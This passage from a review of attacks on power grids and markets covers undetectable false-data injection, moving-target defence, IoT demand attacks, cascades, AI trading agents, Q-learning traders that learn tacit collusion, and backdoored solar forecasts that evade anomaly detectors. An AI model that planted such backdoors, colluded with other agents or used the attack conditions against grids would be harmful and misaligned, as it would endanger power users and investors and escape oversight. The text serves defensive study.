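The number of meters an attacker needs depends on the goal. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on five standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. When they picked the compromised meters at random, the attacker needed roughly 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four in every grid, because some nodes have few neighbours and affect few readings. Changing the estimate of one particular angle to a chosen false value took more meters, up to 27 in the largest grid. The four-meter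 attack only causes an error in some part of the estimate, which may or may not matter in practice.

Researchers have found the linear approximation the hardest assumption to remove. In the full AC model, the expected readings are a nonlinear function h(x), and an undetectable error has the form h(x + c) − h(x). Unlike Hc, this error depends on the current state, so the attacker must know the state at the moment of the attack as well as the network. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that matching the operator's estimate is difficult in practice. According to *Leveraging Convex Relaxation* (2025), choosing the most damaging error is also a hard nonlinear optimisation problem.

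Li and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the AC model also has a corresponding set of undetectable errors. The linear approximation makes these errors easy to calculate but does not cause them. It is still not known how an attacker could learn the AC model's set from measurements alone, without a map of the network.

Even a successful attack only changes an estimate. Liu and colleagues stress that the damage depends on what the control centre does with the false data, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. In the triangle, a false extra 10 megawatts at node 3 might lead dispatch software to start a generator unnecessarily or, if line 1-3 were close to its limit, lead someone to reroute power unnecessarily.

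### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to protect some of the meters against tampering. In the triangle, two protected meters are enough, because any two flows determine both angles and a false third reading would not match them. In general, the protected meters must determine the whole state by themselves, so the operator needs at least as many of them as there are unknown angles. The 300-node test grid would need about 300 of its 1,122 meters protected. Protecting fewer meters rules out some errors and forces an attacker to tamper with more meters to produce others.

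Independent measurements also reveal false readings. A phasor measurement unit measures the voltage angle at a node directly, using satellite time to compare it with angles elsewhere. At node 3 it would show a lag of 0.20 where the false readings imply 0.25. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) note in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that these units are expensive and that replacing the sensing equipment is infeasible for many older systems, which often stay in service for decades. The units also depend on the satellite signal, and Zografopoulos and colleagues report that experiments with real hardware in the loop have reproduced the effect of false satellite timing on angle measurements.

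A cheaper option is to change H. In moving-target defence, devices on the lines change the lines' reactances from time to time, so an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the operator of the triangle raises the reactance of line 1-3 by 50%. The flows on the other two lines must now add up to 1.5 times the flow on line 1-3. An attacker who still adds 0.05 to the last two readings upsets this balance by 0.025, which raises J to about 6 and triggers the alarm. If the operator raises the reactance by only 20%, J is about 1.2 and the attack goes undetected.

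Some errors stay hidden after either change. Adding 0.05 to the reading on line 1-2 and subtracting it from line 2-3 does not change their sum, so changing the reactance of line 1-3 cannot reveal the error. Lakshminarayana and Yau found the same problem in a four-node grid with two attacks. They changed the reactance of each of the four lines in turn by 20%, and every change exposed one attack and missed the other. Random changes therefore do not guarantee detection, and raising all the reactances by the same percentage does not help, because the loop rules stay the same.

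These changes also move the grid away from its cheapest way of running, which raised generation costs by about 0.1% to 1.1% in the four-node example. (One published figure implies a 39% rise, but it is probably a misprint, because the generator outputs listed beside it fit 0.8%.) Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the expense to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack comes. They suggest hourly changes because an eavesdropper would need a few hours of readings to relearn even a 14-node grid.

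Besides its financial cost, moving target defence increases power losses and may make voltages unstable, according to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also warns that attackers who notice the defence may adapt to it. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) argues that a single plan for changing the reactances is too inflexible for operators, and uses a generative model to produce varied plans. A small regular cost may be reasonable for a grid that cannot replace its meters, provided the operator chooses changes for what they detect rather than simply choosing the cheapest.

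### Learned detectors and generated attacks

A learned detector compares new readings with patterns in past ones. Unlike the residual test, it can flag readings that are physically possible but unusual, such as high demand at node 3 at four in the morning. But if its training set contains false readings that passed bad-data detection, it may learn to treat them as normal. A forecasting or control model that uses the estimated state, or a language-model agent that reads it on a screen, receives the whole error c as if it were real.

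Zografopoulos and colleagues list two open problems with purely data-driven detectors, which need representative training data and are fragile when conditions change. Detectors tested only in idealised simulations often fail when exposed to real measurement noise, communication delays and protection equipment. Lakshminarayana and colleagues add that learned detectors are vulnerable to evasion attacks. Retraining and running several different detectors together makes such attacks harder, but takes more computing power and may raise more false alarms.

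The paper on cycle-space detection argues that an attacker and a defender who both learn only from measurements have much the same information, so the defender has no clear advantage. But the grid operator also has a map of the network. The detector that Li and colleagues propose uses this map to find the loops, then learns from past data how the flows around each one should balance. It does not need exact reactances, and each loop can serve as a separate local check.

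The argument for this detector is stronger than the test of it. As Li and colleagues describe it, their simulated attack adds errors at right angles to every possible Hc. By the derivation above, if all meters are equally accurate, such errors raise the residual but leave the estimate unchanged. Detecting them therefore provides little evidence of how the detector would handle errors that change the estimate.

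Detectors need examples of attacks for training and testing, but real ones are scarce. Utilities treat their measurements as commercially sensitive, and attacks written by hand tend to miss the patterns that physics imposes. In *GenAI-FDIA*, Razzaque and Hira (2026) used generative models to produce examples instead. They compared 20 models on three simulated grids and ran the resulting false readings through several detectors. One was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of readings and flags any sequence it reproduces badly.

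| Simulated grid | False readings that passed the residual test | False readings that the neural network missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, linear (DC) model | At least 86.6% for every generator | None for 19 generators, 7.4% for the other |
| 30 nodes, linear (DC) model | Varied widely between generators | None |
| 14 nodes, AC model | 100% | 23.6% to 93.5%, depending on the generator |

The residual test did badly, as the theorem suggests it would. The neural network's results are more useful because they show that a detector can catch nearly all attacks on two linear grids but miss most on an AC grid. The cause is unclear. The AC grid has different physics, but it also had 35,130 sets of readings, compared with 2,000 for each linear grid, which gave the generators far more to learn from. A third detector, which isolates unusual readings with random decision trees, missed up to 48.6% of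 attacks on the 14-node linear grid, where the neural network caught nearly all of them.

Razzaque and Hira also argue that previous work reporting evasion rates above 90% for physics-based generators on 30-node grids compared normal readings and attacks in different units. They say this mismatch, a factor of about 1,600, made the alarm threshold meaningless.

The abstract of their own paper states that attacks became less stealthy when the attacker knew less about the network. But the experiment behind this claim measured how closely the generated attacks resembled the reference ones, and the resemblance mostly weakened as the attacker's knowledge increased. It is therefore unclear how much protection a utility gains by keeping its network layout secret. All three grids were simulated because commercial confidentiality made field recordings unavailable, and detection rates on a working grid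 could be quite different.

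## Models of feedback loops and cascading failures

A false meter reading or rumour does most of its harm through the reactions to it. When those reactions change the next readings or prices, the system reacts again, and the original error can shrink or grow over many rounds. Researchers study this with mathematics and simulation, which show what follows from an assumed set of rules. Real grids and markets may follow other rules, and changing a single assumption greatly alters some of the best-known results.

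### Loop gain

The loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round a feedback loop, divided by its size before. If the gain is 0.5, a disturbance of 1 causes a second one of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and all the rounds together add up to 2. For any gain g between −1 and 1,

total effect = first disturbance / (1 − g)

If the gain is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last, so their total grows without limit. After ten rounds, the disturbance is about 2.6 times its first size (1.1¹⁰).

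The total effect of a shock rises steeply as the feedback loop's gain, the size of each round of reactions relative to the last, approaches 1. The total is 2 times the original shock at a gain of 0.5, 5 times at 0.8 and 20 times at 0.95, so a system that has absorbed small shocks for years can become fragile after a modest change in how strongly its parts react. An attacker can therefore manipulate a feedback loop by adding a disturbance when the gain is already high, or by raising the gain. Limits on automatic responses help by lowering the gain.

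Most control loops have a negative gain, because the response opposes the disturbance. When frequency falls, for example, governors add power. With a gain of −0.5, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and continues to shrink toward zero. But if the response is so strong or so late that the gain falls below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

### How an overloaded line passes on its load

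Suppose three identical lines run side by side between a power station and a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the city uses 240 megawatts, each line carries 80. When a fault disconnects one line, the other two must carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them as well and the city loses power. If the city uses only 180 megawatts, the remaining two lines carry 90 each and stay connected.

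Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. In this example, they would send no more than 200 megawatts over the three lines, although the lines could carry 300 together. In a real network, the diverted power spreads over many routes according to their reactances, so operators use software to test the loss of each component in advance. The criterion protects less well against an attacker, who may disable several components at once.

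### Failures that cross between networks

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks of equal size in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and it remains connected to the largest surviving group in its own network. Removing some stations disables their computers. This cuts other computers off from the largest group, which disables more stations, until the damage stops spreading or no large group is left.

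If the links within each network are random and each node has k links on average, a single network keeps a large connected group as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the first damage. The dependent pair needs more than 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network loses its large connected group only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, with about 31% of the nodes still working just above the threshold and almost none just below it.

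Hubs, the nodes with many links, hold a single network together under random damage, but they are a weakness when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and for the same average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more nodes that are easy to cut off.

Simulations agreed closely with the mathematics, which is exact for very large random networks but less informative about any particular grid. The model contains no power flows, so a station fails when it loses contact with the main group, even if the lines are lightly loaded. Many real stations can run for a time without contact, and control equipment often has batteries. Such backups are the natural defence because they weaken the one-to-one dependence that drives the collapse.

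### Attacks through coordinated demand

An attacker might also disturb a grid without touching its control system. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who has taken over many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them all on or off at once. Bad-data detection doesn't help because the meter readings are accurate. Demand has changed, so the forecast used to plan dispatch is wrong.

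A large jump in demand can pull frequency down faster than governors can respond, until relays disconnect the generators to protect them. In a standard nine-node model, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. A smaller jump leaves the frequency stable but may overload lines. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. In a model of the same grid in 2004, a 1% rise disconnected one line and no customers, and a 10% rise cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the lines may have been closer to their limits in 2008.

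They also acknowledge that they did not fully model the controls that limit a cascade, so their results may describe the worst case. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added those controls. The most important is under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects blocks of customers when frequency falls too low, sparing hospitals and other critical users. In the nine-node model, a 15% rise in demand disconnected all the generators without load shedding and none with it.

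Huang and colleagues then simulated a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes:

| Sudden change in demand | Equivalent number of air conditioners | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Small fall in frequency; no protection needed to act |
| 10% rise | More than 8 million | 5% of demand disconnected; no cascade |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Up to 25% of demand disconnected in stages; parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies |
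| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected; frequency settled near normal |

None of these attacks caused a system-wide blackout. The reply also argues that a grid which collapses after a 1% rise in demand cannot have met the N−1 criterion. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 megawatts.

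Soltan and colleagues' model disconnects a line as soon as it exceeds its capacity, whereas the relays in the reply start their countdown only at twice the line's limit. This higher threshold probably did not decide the results for the 1% and 10% rises, because neither left any additional line overloaded. Load shedding and the larger reserves explain more of the difference in results.

The reply by Huang and colleagues is the better guide to a well-run grid, but they assume that the protections work and that the compromised appliances are spread evenly across the grid. They note that some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to act. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) found that an attacker who knew more about the grid's condition succeeded more often in a 39-node model, and they proposed adjusting the load-shedding scheme in response. Even if an attack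 is contained, disconnecting 5% of demand in a large region leaves many people without power.

Operators can also prepare for such attacks when they plan dispatch. Soltan, Mittal and Poor's *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* presents algorithms that set generators' output so that no line would be overloaded immediately after a demand attack. A less cautious version accepts brief overloads if the operator can show in advance that changing the generators' output would clear them quickly. Both versions require an estimate of how much demand an attacker could control.

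### Price forecasts and flexible demand

Many customers can also change their demand at the same time without any compromised appliances, if they respond to the same price forecast. In a toy market, each day's forecast is the previous day's price. Flexible customers use 50 megawatts less for every £1 rise in the forecast, and each megawatt less lowers the actual price by 1p. If someone corrupts one forecast so that it is £10 too high, customers cut their use by 500 megawatts and the price falls to £5 below normal. That makes the next forecast £5 too low, so customers use 250 megawatts more than normal and the price rises to £2.50 above normal. Each error is half the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction (a gain of −0.5), so the error dies away after a few days.

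If more customers join and the response grows to 110 megawatts per £1, the gain becomes −1.1, even though the forecasting method and the attack are unchanged. The same £10 error leads to prices £11 too low, then £12.10 too high, and the swings keep growing until customers run out of flexible demand. Forecasters can weaken the feedback by predicting how customers will respond to the forecast. Alternatively, customers can submit bids stating how much they would buy at each price, so that the market sets price and demand together.

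The gain in the toy market depends entirely on how strong the response is assumed to be. Huang and colleagues report that in 2019, programmes that pay customers to cut demand at peak times mostly involved large commercial users and government sites, which were often asked by phone. The gain stays low when people can ignore a request. Huang and colleagues expect more opportunities for attack as these programmes reach households and become automatic.

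### Learned load shedding against instability attacks

Load shedding normally works by disconnecting some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. In an instability attack, the problem is instead a feedback loop added by the attacker, which makes small oscillations grow until equipment disconnects. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 14-node grid in which disconnecting the same customers stopped one attack and made another worse. A fixed list of customers to disconnect is therefore unreliable.

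The defence has two stages. An existing method for analysing oscillations checks recent measurements and raises an alarm if an oscillation is growing. A neural network then takes ten seconds of measurements and, for each block of customers, predicts whether disconnecting it would steady the grid. A person or another program makes the final choice.

Tackett and colleagues trained and tested the network on 12,808 simulated cases. On the 2,561 test cases, 95% of the disconnections it labelled as helpful steadied the grid, and it found 68% of the helpful ones. They chose this balance because a wrong disconnection is more dangerous than missing a helpful one. Overall accuracy was 92%, but a program that labelled every disconnection unhelpful would have scored 77%. For some attacks no single disconnection worked, so even a perfect classifier would need another defence.

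About half of the possible combinations of attack and disconnection are missing from the data, partly because the simulator failed on them. If it failed most often on violent oscillations, the reported accuracy may be too high. The method also needs fast measurements from the whole grid, which many older monitoring systems cannot supply. Tackett and colleagues did not test false data injection, although falsifying a sensor's readings is an obvious way to mislead a classifier that relies on them. They also warn against running an independent version of the method in each area, because many local controllers disconnecting customers at once could themselves destabilise the grid.

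### Fire sales and shared selling rules

A forced sale can spread stress through a market much as an overloaded line does through a power grid. When a fund has to sell an asset after a loss, the sale pushes the price down, which reduces the value of everyone else's holdings of that asset and may force other owners to sell too. Economists call this a fire sale. It can spread between owners who have no contract or other link except that they hold the same asset.

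Suppose 100 agents hold the same stock, and each sale lowers its price by 0.02 percentage points. If all of them sell once the price has fallen by 1%, a 1% shock triggers 100 sales and becomes a 3% fall. If their thresholds are instead spaced 0.1 points apart, starting at 1%, the same shock triggers only the first agent's sale, and the selling stops with the price 1.02% below its starting point.

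Spacing out the agents' thresholds works less well against larger shocks. Beyond the first threshold, each further fall of 0.1 points triggers one sale, which adds another 0.02 points to the fall, so the loop gain is 0.2. A 5% shock passes many thresholds at once and becomes a fall of about 6%, compared with 7% if all the agents share one threshold.

Thresholds may coincide because firms use the same risk model or keep a supplier's default settings. A shared forecasting model can also make agents sell together by giving them all the same wrong prediction, which is a common-mode failure. Shared thresholds and shared forecasts can have quite different effects on the market.

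### A model of AI-managed wealth

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many ordinary investors. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, applies an automatic risk check and trades without waiting for approval. Few financial firms give their agents this much freedom today. The simulated agents follow fixed formulas and contain no language models, but Kohli based the correlation between their views on measurements of real models.

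One of the paper's theoretical results is a liquidation multiplier:

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ), where κ = πελα / D

Here α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of their wealth under an automatic selling rule, and ε is how much that rule sells for a given fall in price. The ratio λ/D is how far a sale of a given size moves the price. Together they give the loop gain κ. If κ is 0.2 when agents manage 10% of the market, an initial fall in price grows by a quarter. At 25%, the fall doubles, and at 50%, κ reaches 1 and the formula gives no limit to the fall.

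The formula assumes that a sale's effect on the price is proportional to its size. Kohli's full model instead uses a square-root law, a standard result in research on trading, under which selling four times as much moves the price twice as far. This makes cascades self-limiting, and the simulations showed no threshold at which they became explosive for agents' shares of up to 15%. Even with proportional price effects and selling rules for every agent, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from many agents selling at the same time, and little from sales that trigger further sales. This depends on other traders staying in the market. When Kohli let stress multiply the price effect of agents' trades by up to three, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

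#### Calibration and size of the effect

Kohli drew the underlying price movements from 8,312 days of returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The AI providers' market shares came from chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. Other important inputs are assumptions. In the baseline, agents manage 5% of the market, half of them cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

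The main measure is the five-day fall caused by the agents alone that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility could miss the risk. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an automated adviser with the same views that reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates. The ratio is uncertain. At the baseline market share, it was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

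Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added at 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but made the 2008 fall 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The 2020 figure may be too high because the replay treats actual prices as the market without agents, though those prices already include the effects of automated selling by funds at the time.

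#### Model concentration and shared misinformation

Concentration among AI providers makes agents' views much less independent. With the measured usage shares, the views of millions of clients' agents vary together as if they came from only about two independent investors. Perfect diversity among providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

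Yet concentration did not increase market-wide selling. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views move money between companies and leave the total invested much the same. But the automatic risk rules make agents sell everything at once. Kohli concludes that using a variety of models helps reduce crowding into individual shares, though the simulations support this only weakly. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the measure of crowding by 1% in the baseline, within the margin of error, and by 5% when agents traded more boldly on their views.

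Concentration mattered much more for misinformation. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days, as a poisoned news source might. When only one provider's agents received it, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider had 80% of all agents. The fall was 0.67% at a 40% share and 0.19% at 10%. When every provider's agents received it, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% however many providers there were. Using several providers therefore limits the harm from one compromised provider but gives little protection against a false report that reaches all of them.

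#### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated prices and clients, so that chance differences between runs would not distort the comparison.

| Remedy | Change in the bad five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised views | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to agents' views | From no change to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
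| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 43% to 52% smaller |
| Cap on agents' total daily trading under stress | 27% to 59% smaller, depending on how tight it is |
| Last three combined | 63% smaller |

The most effective single changes either worked like the spaced thresholds in the toy case or limited how much agents could sell at once. Giving agents different settings worked best for selling rules that react to volatility, since all agents see the same volatility, while slower trading worked best for rules that react to losses. A simplified proof in the same paper had suggested the reverse because it covered only the agents' reaction to their own trades, not volatility from other causes.

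The combined remedy reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. Kohli's finding that it has no measurable cost to clients is less certain. The main comparison showed a small gain, but in most of the alternative runs the margin of error exceeded one percentage point of return a year, and a loss of that size would be substantial for a saver.

Regulators would need to know how much the agents trade in total. Kohli proposes that platforms combine their clients' trades into one encrypted total and add a little random noise, so that the regulator never sees an individual's trades. Across 240 simulated markets with widely varying settings, an index based on this total explained 56% of the variation in later bad falls, while provider concentration explained none. All 240 share the same basic design and leave out strategic traders, who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell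 ahead of them, so a real market could be calmer or more fragile than any of the simulated ones.

### Learning traders that come to collude

Trading programs can harm a market even without an attack on them or any panic selling. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several traders who know what an asset is worth, alongside others who trade at random or respond only to price. A large order by an informed trader moves the price and reveals part of what the trader knows. If all the informed traders hold back, each earns more than under competition, but each has an incentive to trade more while the others hold back.

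The simulated traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. They cannot communicate, and their programmers did not tell them to cooperate. They still learned, in two different ways, to trade less aggressively and earn higher profits than they would under competition.

When there is little random trading and prices respond weakly to information, the programs learn to punish departures from restrained trading. If the price moves far from the level that restraint would produce, they all trade aggressively, which cuts everyone's profits. This threat makes it unprofitable for any one program to abandon restraint.

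When random trading is heavy or prices are efficient, the programs hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose an aggressive order gains £10 or loses £8 with equal chance, while a cautious one always gains £0.50. The aggressive order earns more on average, £1 compared with £0.50. But a program that loses £8 on an early attempt may stop using the aggressive order and never correct its low estimate of the order's value. A lucky early gain doesn't have a lasting effect, because the program keeps using the order and its estimate moves back towards the average. Over time the programs discard aggressive strategies and keep cautious ones.

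Both routes left the simulated market with less liquidity and less accurate prices. Lower liquidity would also make the market more vulnerable to a forced sale, although the simulations do not test this. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper says its traders have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters legally, because a regulator who must prove an agreement would find none, but it does not affect the simulated harm to other investors.

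Dou and colleagues call their work a qualitative proof of concept. Every informed trader in the simulations uses the same algorithm with the same settings, which they say helps produce collusion but is not strictly necessary. They acknowledge that more advanced algorithms could disrupt the collusion that comes from flawed learning, but argue that traders would avoid them for fear of starting a race that leaves everyone with minimal profits. That seems doubtful, since a firm that expects its rivals to upgrade has good reason to upgrade first. This kind of collusion also weakens when programs forget past results more slowly, because one bad result then has less influence on their estimates, but slower forgetting would not stop collusion between programs that had learned to punish one another.

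## Experiments on forecasting and control models for power grids

Unlike a simulated feedback loop, a learned model has no researcher-written rules to inspect, so researchers test it by experiment. They run the model on the same data with and without an attack and measure the difference. Most of these experiments on grids test either forecasting models whose output feeds into dispatch or agents that learn to relieve overloaded lines.

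### Load forecasts and altered weather data

Demand for electricity depends heavily on temperature, and utilities often get their weather forecasts from outside companies. An attacker might therefore corrupt a demand forecast without entering the utility's own systems. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) tested this on hourly demand in Switzerland. Its three neural networks had average errors of 1.5% to 1.7%, which rose to between 9% and 13% when a simulated attacker shifted the input temperatures by up to 4°F (about 2°C). The attacker did not know the networks' parameters, but had either the same training data or the ability to submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts.

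The researchers then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators. Forecasts that were too high led the operator to start generators unnecessarily, and on some days the extra cost equalled four or five hours of normal operation. Forecasts that were too low did more harm, because too few generators were running to meet demand. Over ten simulated weeks, the operator had to disconnect customers on 27% to 31% of days, depending on the attack method.

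Those percentages are probably too high for a real grid. The simulated operator holds only 3% of forecast demand in reserve and schedules generators once a day. A real control room would notice the shortfall developing and could start fast generators or import power. But the simulation also omits the limits on how much power lines can carry, which could make a bad schedule worse. A utility can also compare temperatures from two suppliers, although unaltered forecasts often differ by a degree or two.

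### How forecast errors turn into costs

Later experiments tested how few inputs an attacker needs to change. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker with full access to the model could raise the error of household power forecasts to as much as 2.42 times its usual level while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. However, they measured the error only on the altered steps. If a tenth of the steps have 2.42 times the usual error and the rest are normal, the root-mean-square error over the whole period rises by only about 22%. The method also targets steps where the model's range of likely values is unusually wide. The paper treats a wide range as a sign of confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, so some of the extra error may come from moments that are hard to forecast even without an attack.

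A larger forecast error does not always cost more. Suppose a factory can choose when to run, and electricity costs £40 per megawatt-hour at night and £80 by day. If the forecast is £70 for night and £110 for day, both figures are off by £30, but the factory still runs at night. If the forecast is £65 for night and £55 for day, both figures are off by only £25, but the factory runs by day and pays twice as much.

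*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) simulates attacks on the price forecasts of industrial users on the German market. One attack tried to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and another tried to invert the day's price pattern. The first caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factories much more. Without an attack, flexible production saved 3.2% to 8.3% of the electricity bill. Under attacks that a person would probably not notice, the factories kept about 90% of that saving. Changes five times as large wiped out the saving for the most flexible factories, but would be easy to spot. The simulations take market prices as given, so they leave out the feedback loop that could develop if many customers reacted to the same false forecast.

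Conversely, a tiny error can do serious harm when a grid has no spare capacity. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, sometimes by forming microgrids, small sections that can run on their own. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, altered the weather data behind some of the demand forecasts for a simulated 123-node network. Changing four to eight input values made the restoration plan fail in three of the four microgrids. In the worst case, 81% of demand stayed disconnected.

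In that microgrid, though, the forecast was only 22 kilowatts below the actual demand of 2,844 kilowatts. This 0.8% error is smaller than the usual error in the Swiss forecasts, so the plan could easily have failed without an attack. The result is therefore better evidence that the plan was fragile than that the attack was powerful. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping generation in reserve and planning for uncertain demand, which would also help against ordinary forecasting errors.

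### Backdoored forecasts that detectors missed

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in models that forecast solar output and other local energy resources. The models were nearly as accurate as clean ones until the trigger appeared. Dispatch then cost an average of 18.5% more than the best possible plan across four test networks, compared with 1.3% more for a clean model. Voltages went outside their permitted range 0.28% of the time, up from 0.07%, so most of the harm in this task was financial. In a more complex task, one false forecast overestimated solar output, so the batteries charged too little in advance and the network had to buy power at peak prices.

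Two learned anomaly detectors did barely better than chance at recognising the altered data, scoring 0.504 and 0.505 where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The same detectors scored up to 0.82 against older attacks. Some of those attacks produced readings that a simple physical check could catch, such as solar power at night, but the new backdoor produced almost no such readings.

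A utility can make such an attack harder by controlling where its training data and live data come from. It could also compare the forecast with one from a separately trained model, provided the two models do not share corrupted data. The experiment did not test either defence.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Control models are harder to test than forecasting models because each action changes the grid that the model must manage next. Many researchers use Grid2Op, the simulator built for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which began in 2019. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that the simulator calculates physical power flows while the agent deals with unpredictable renewable output and the sudden loss of lines.

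Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives data on electricity demand, generator output, the flow on each line and how the lines connect. It can change generators' output, switch lines on or off, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that join the lines attached to them. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes power can take, which may relieve an overloaded line without disconnecting any customers. The grids grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 59-line grid has about 2 × 10²¹ possible arrangements, which is too many to check one by one.

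The first competition scored agents on the spare capacity of the lines, as Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, give a later version of the score for each step:

reward = C − (energy lost in the lines + cost of changing generators' output)

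The constant C is large enough to keep the reward positive during normal operation. An agent receives no reward for a blackout, so it gains much more from keeping the grid running than from running it cheaply.

The competition's organisers also added an opponent that disconnects power lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, wanted its attacks to be dangerous but spread fairly evenly over the lines, so that contestants could not predict them. In the 2021 competition, the opponent attacked at random times, about once a day, and never disconnected more than one line at a time, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021).

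### Attacks on competition winners

Pan and colleagues trained a more dangerous opponent by rewarding it whenever the agent did badly. It could cut a line every 50 steps, about six times as often as the opponent in the 2021 competition. The attack took lines out of service and involved no false data.

The winner of one 2020 competition normally survived 738 of 864 steps (three simulated days) on a grid with 36 substations, but only 55 under random line cuts and 35 against the trained opponent. The winner of the other 2020 competition normally survived all 864 steps, but only 104 under random line cuts and 7 against the trained opponent. An opponent trained against a copy of one agent also defeated others, so keeping an agent's code secret gives limited protection. A third-placed agent did worse than one of the winners in normal conditions but survived 98 steps against this opponent, compared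 with the winner's 18. A competition score can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves under attack.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, altered the agent's input data and left the grid intact. Their attack lowered the average reward by 79%, from 202 to 42, while random noise lowered it by 17%. They had trained the agent themselves, and it was weak, surviving only 18 steps on average without an attack. The spread they report in survival times under random noise is also impossibly large for 200 runs with the stated average. These problems make the size of the difference less reliable than the finding that a calculated attack is worse than noise.

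The same researchers compared learned voltage controllers with a conventional one that uses simplified grid equations. On a 39-node grid, the attack raised the conventional controller's average penalty from 1.4 to 2.4. It raised the two learned controllers' average penalties from 1.4 to 8.2 and from 2.9 to 15.4. This is a good reason to keep a conventional controller available as a fallback.

### Why random tests overstate safety

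*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) compares three ways of corrupting a Grid2Op agent's data on a 14-node grid while leaving the actual grid unchanged. It measures the agent's total reward, survival time and reward per action.

- Random errors imitated faulty equipment. At each step, there was a fixed chance that one more reading would drop to zero or change by a random factor, and each error lasted half an hour on average. With a 20% chance per step, about one reading was wrong at any moment, and the agent survived about 95% as long as usual.
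- Calculated errors changed readings by up to 10% to make the agent's best action seem less attractive. Total reward and survival time stayed above 90% of normal.
- A second learning agent chose when to interfere and which readings to change. All three measures fell below 30% of normal.

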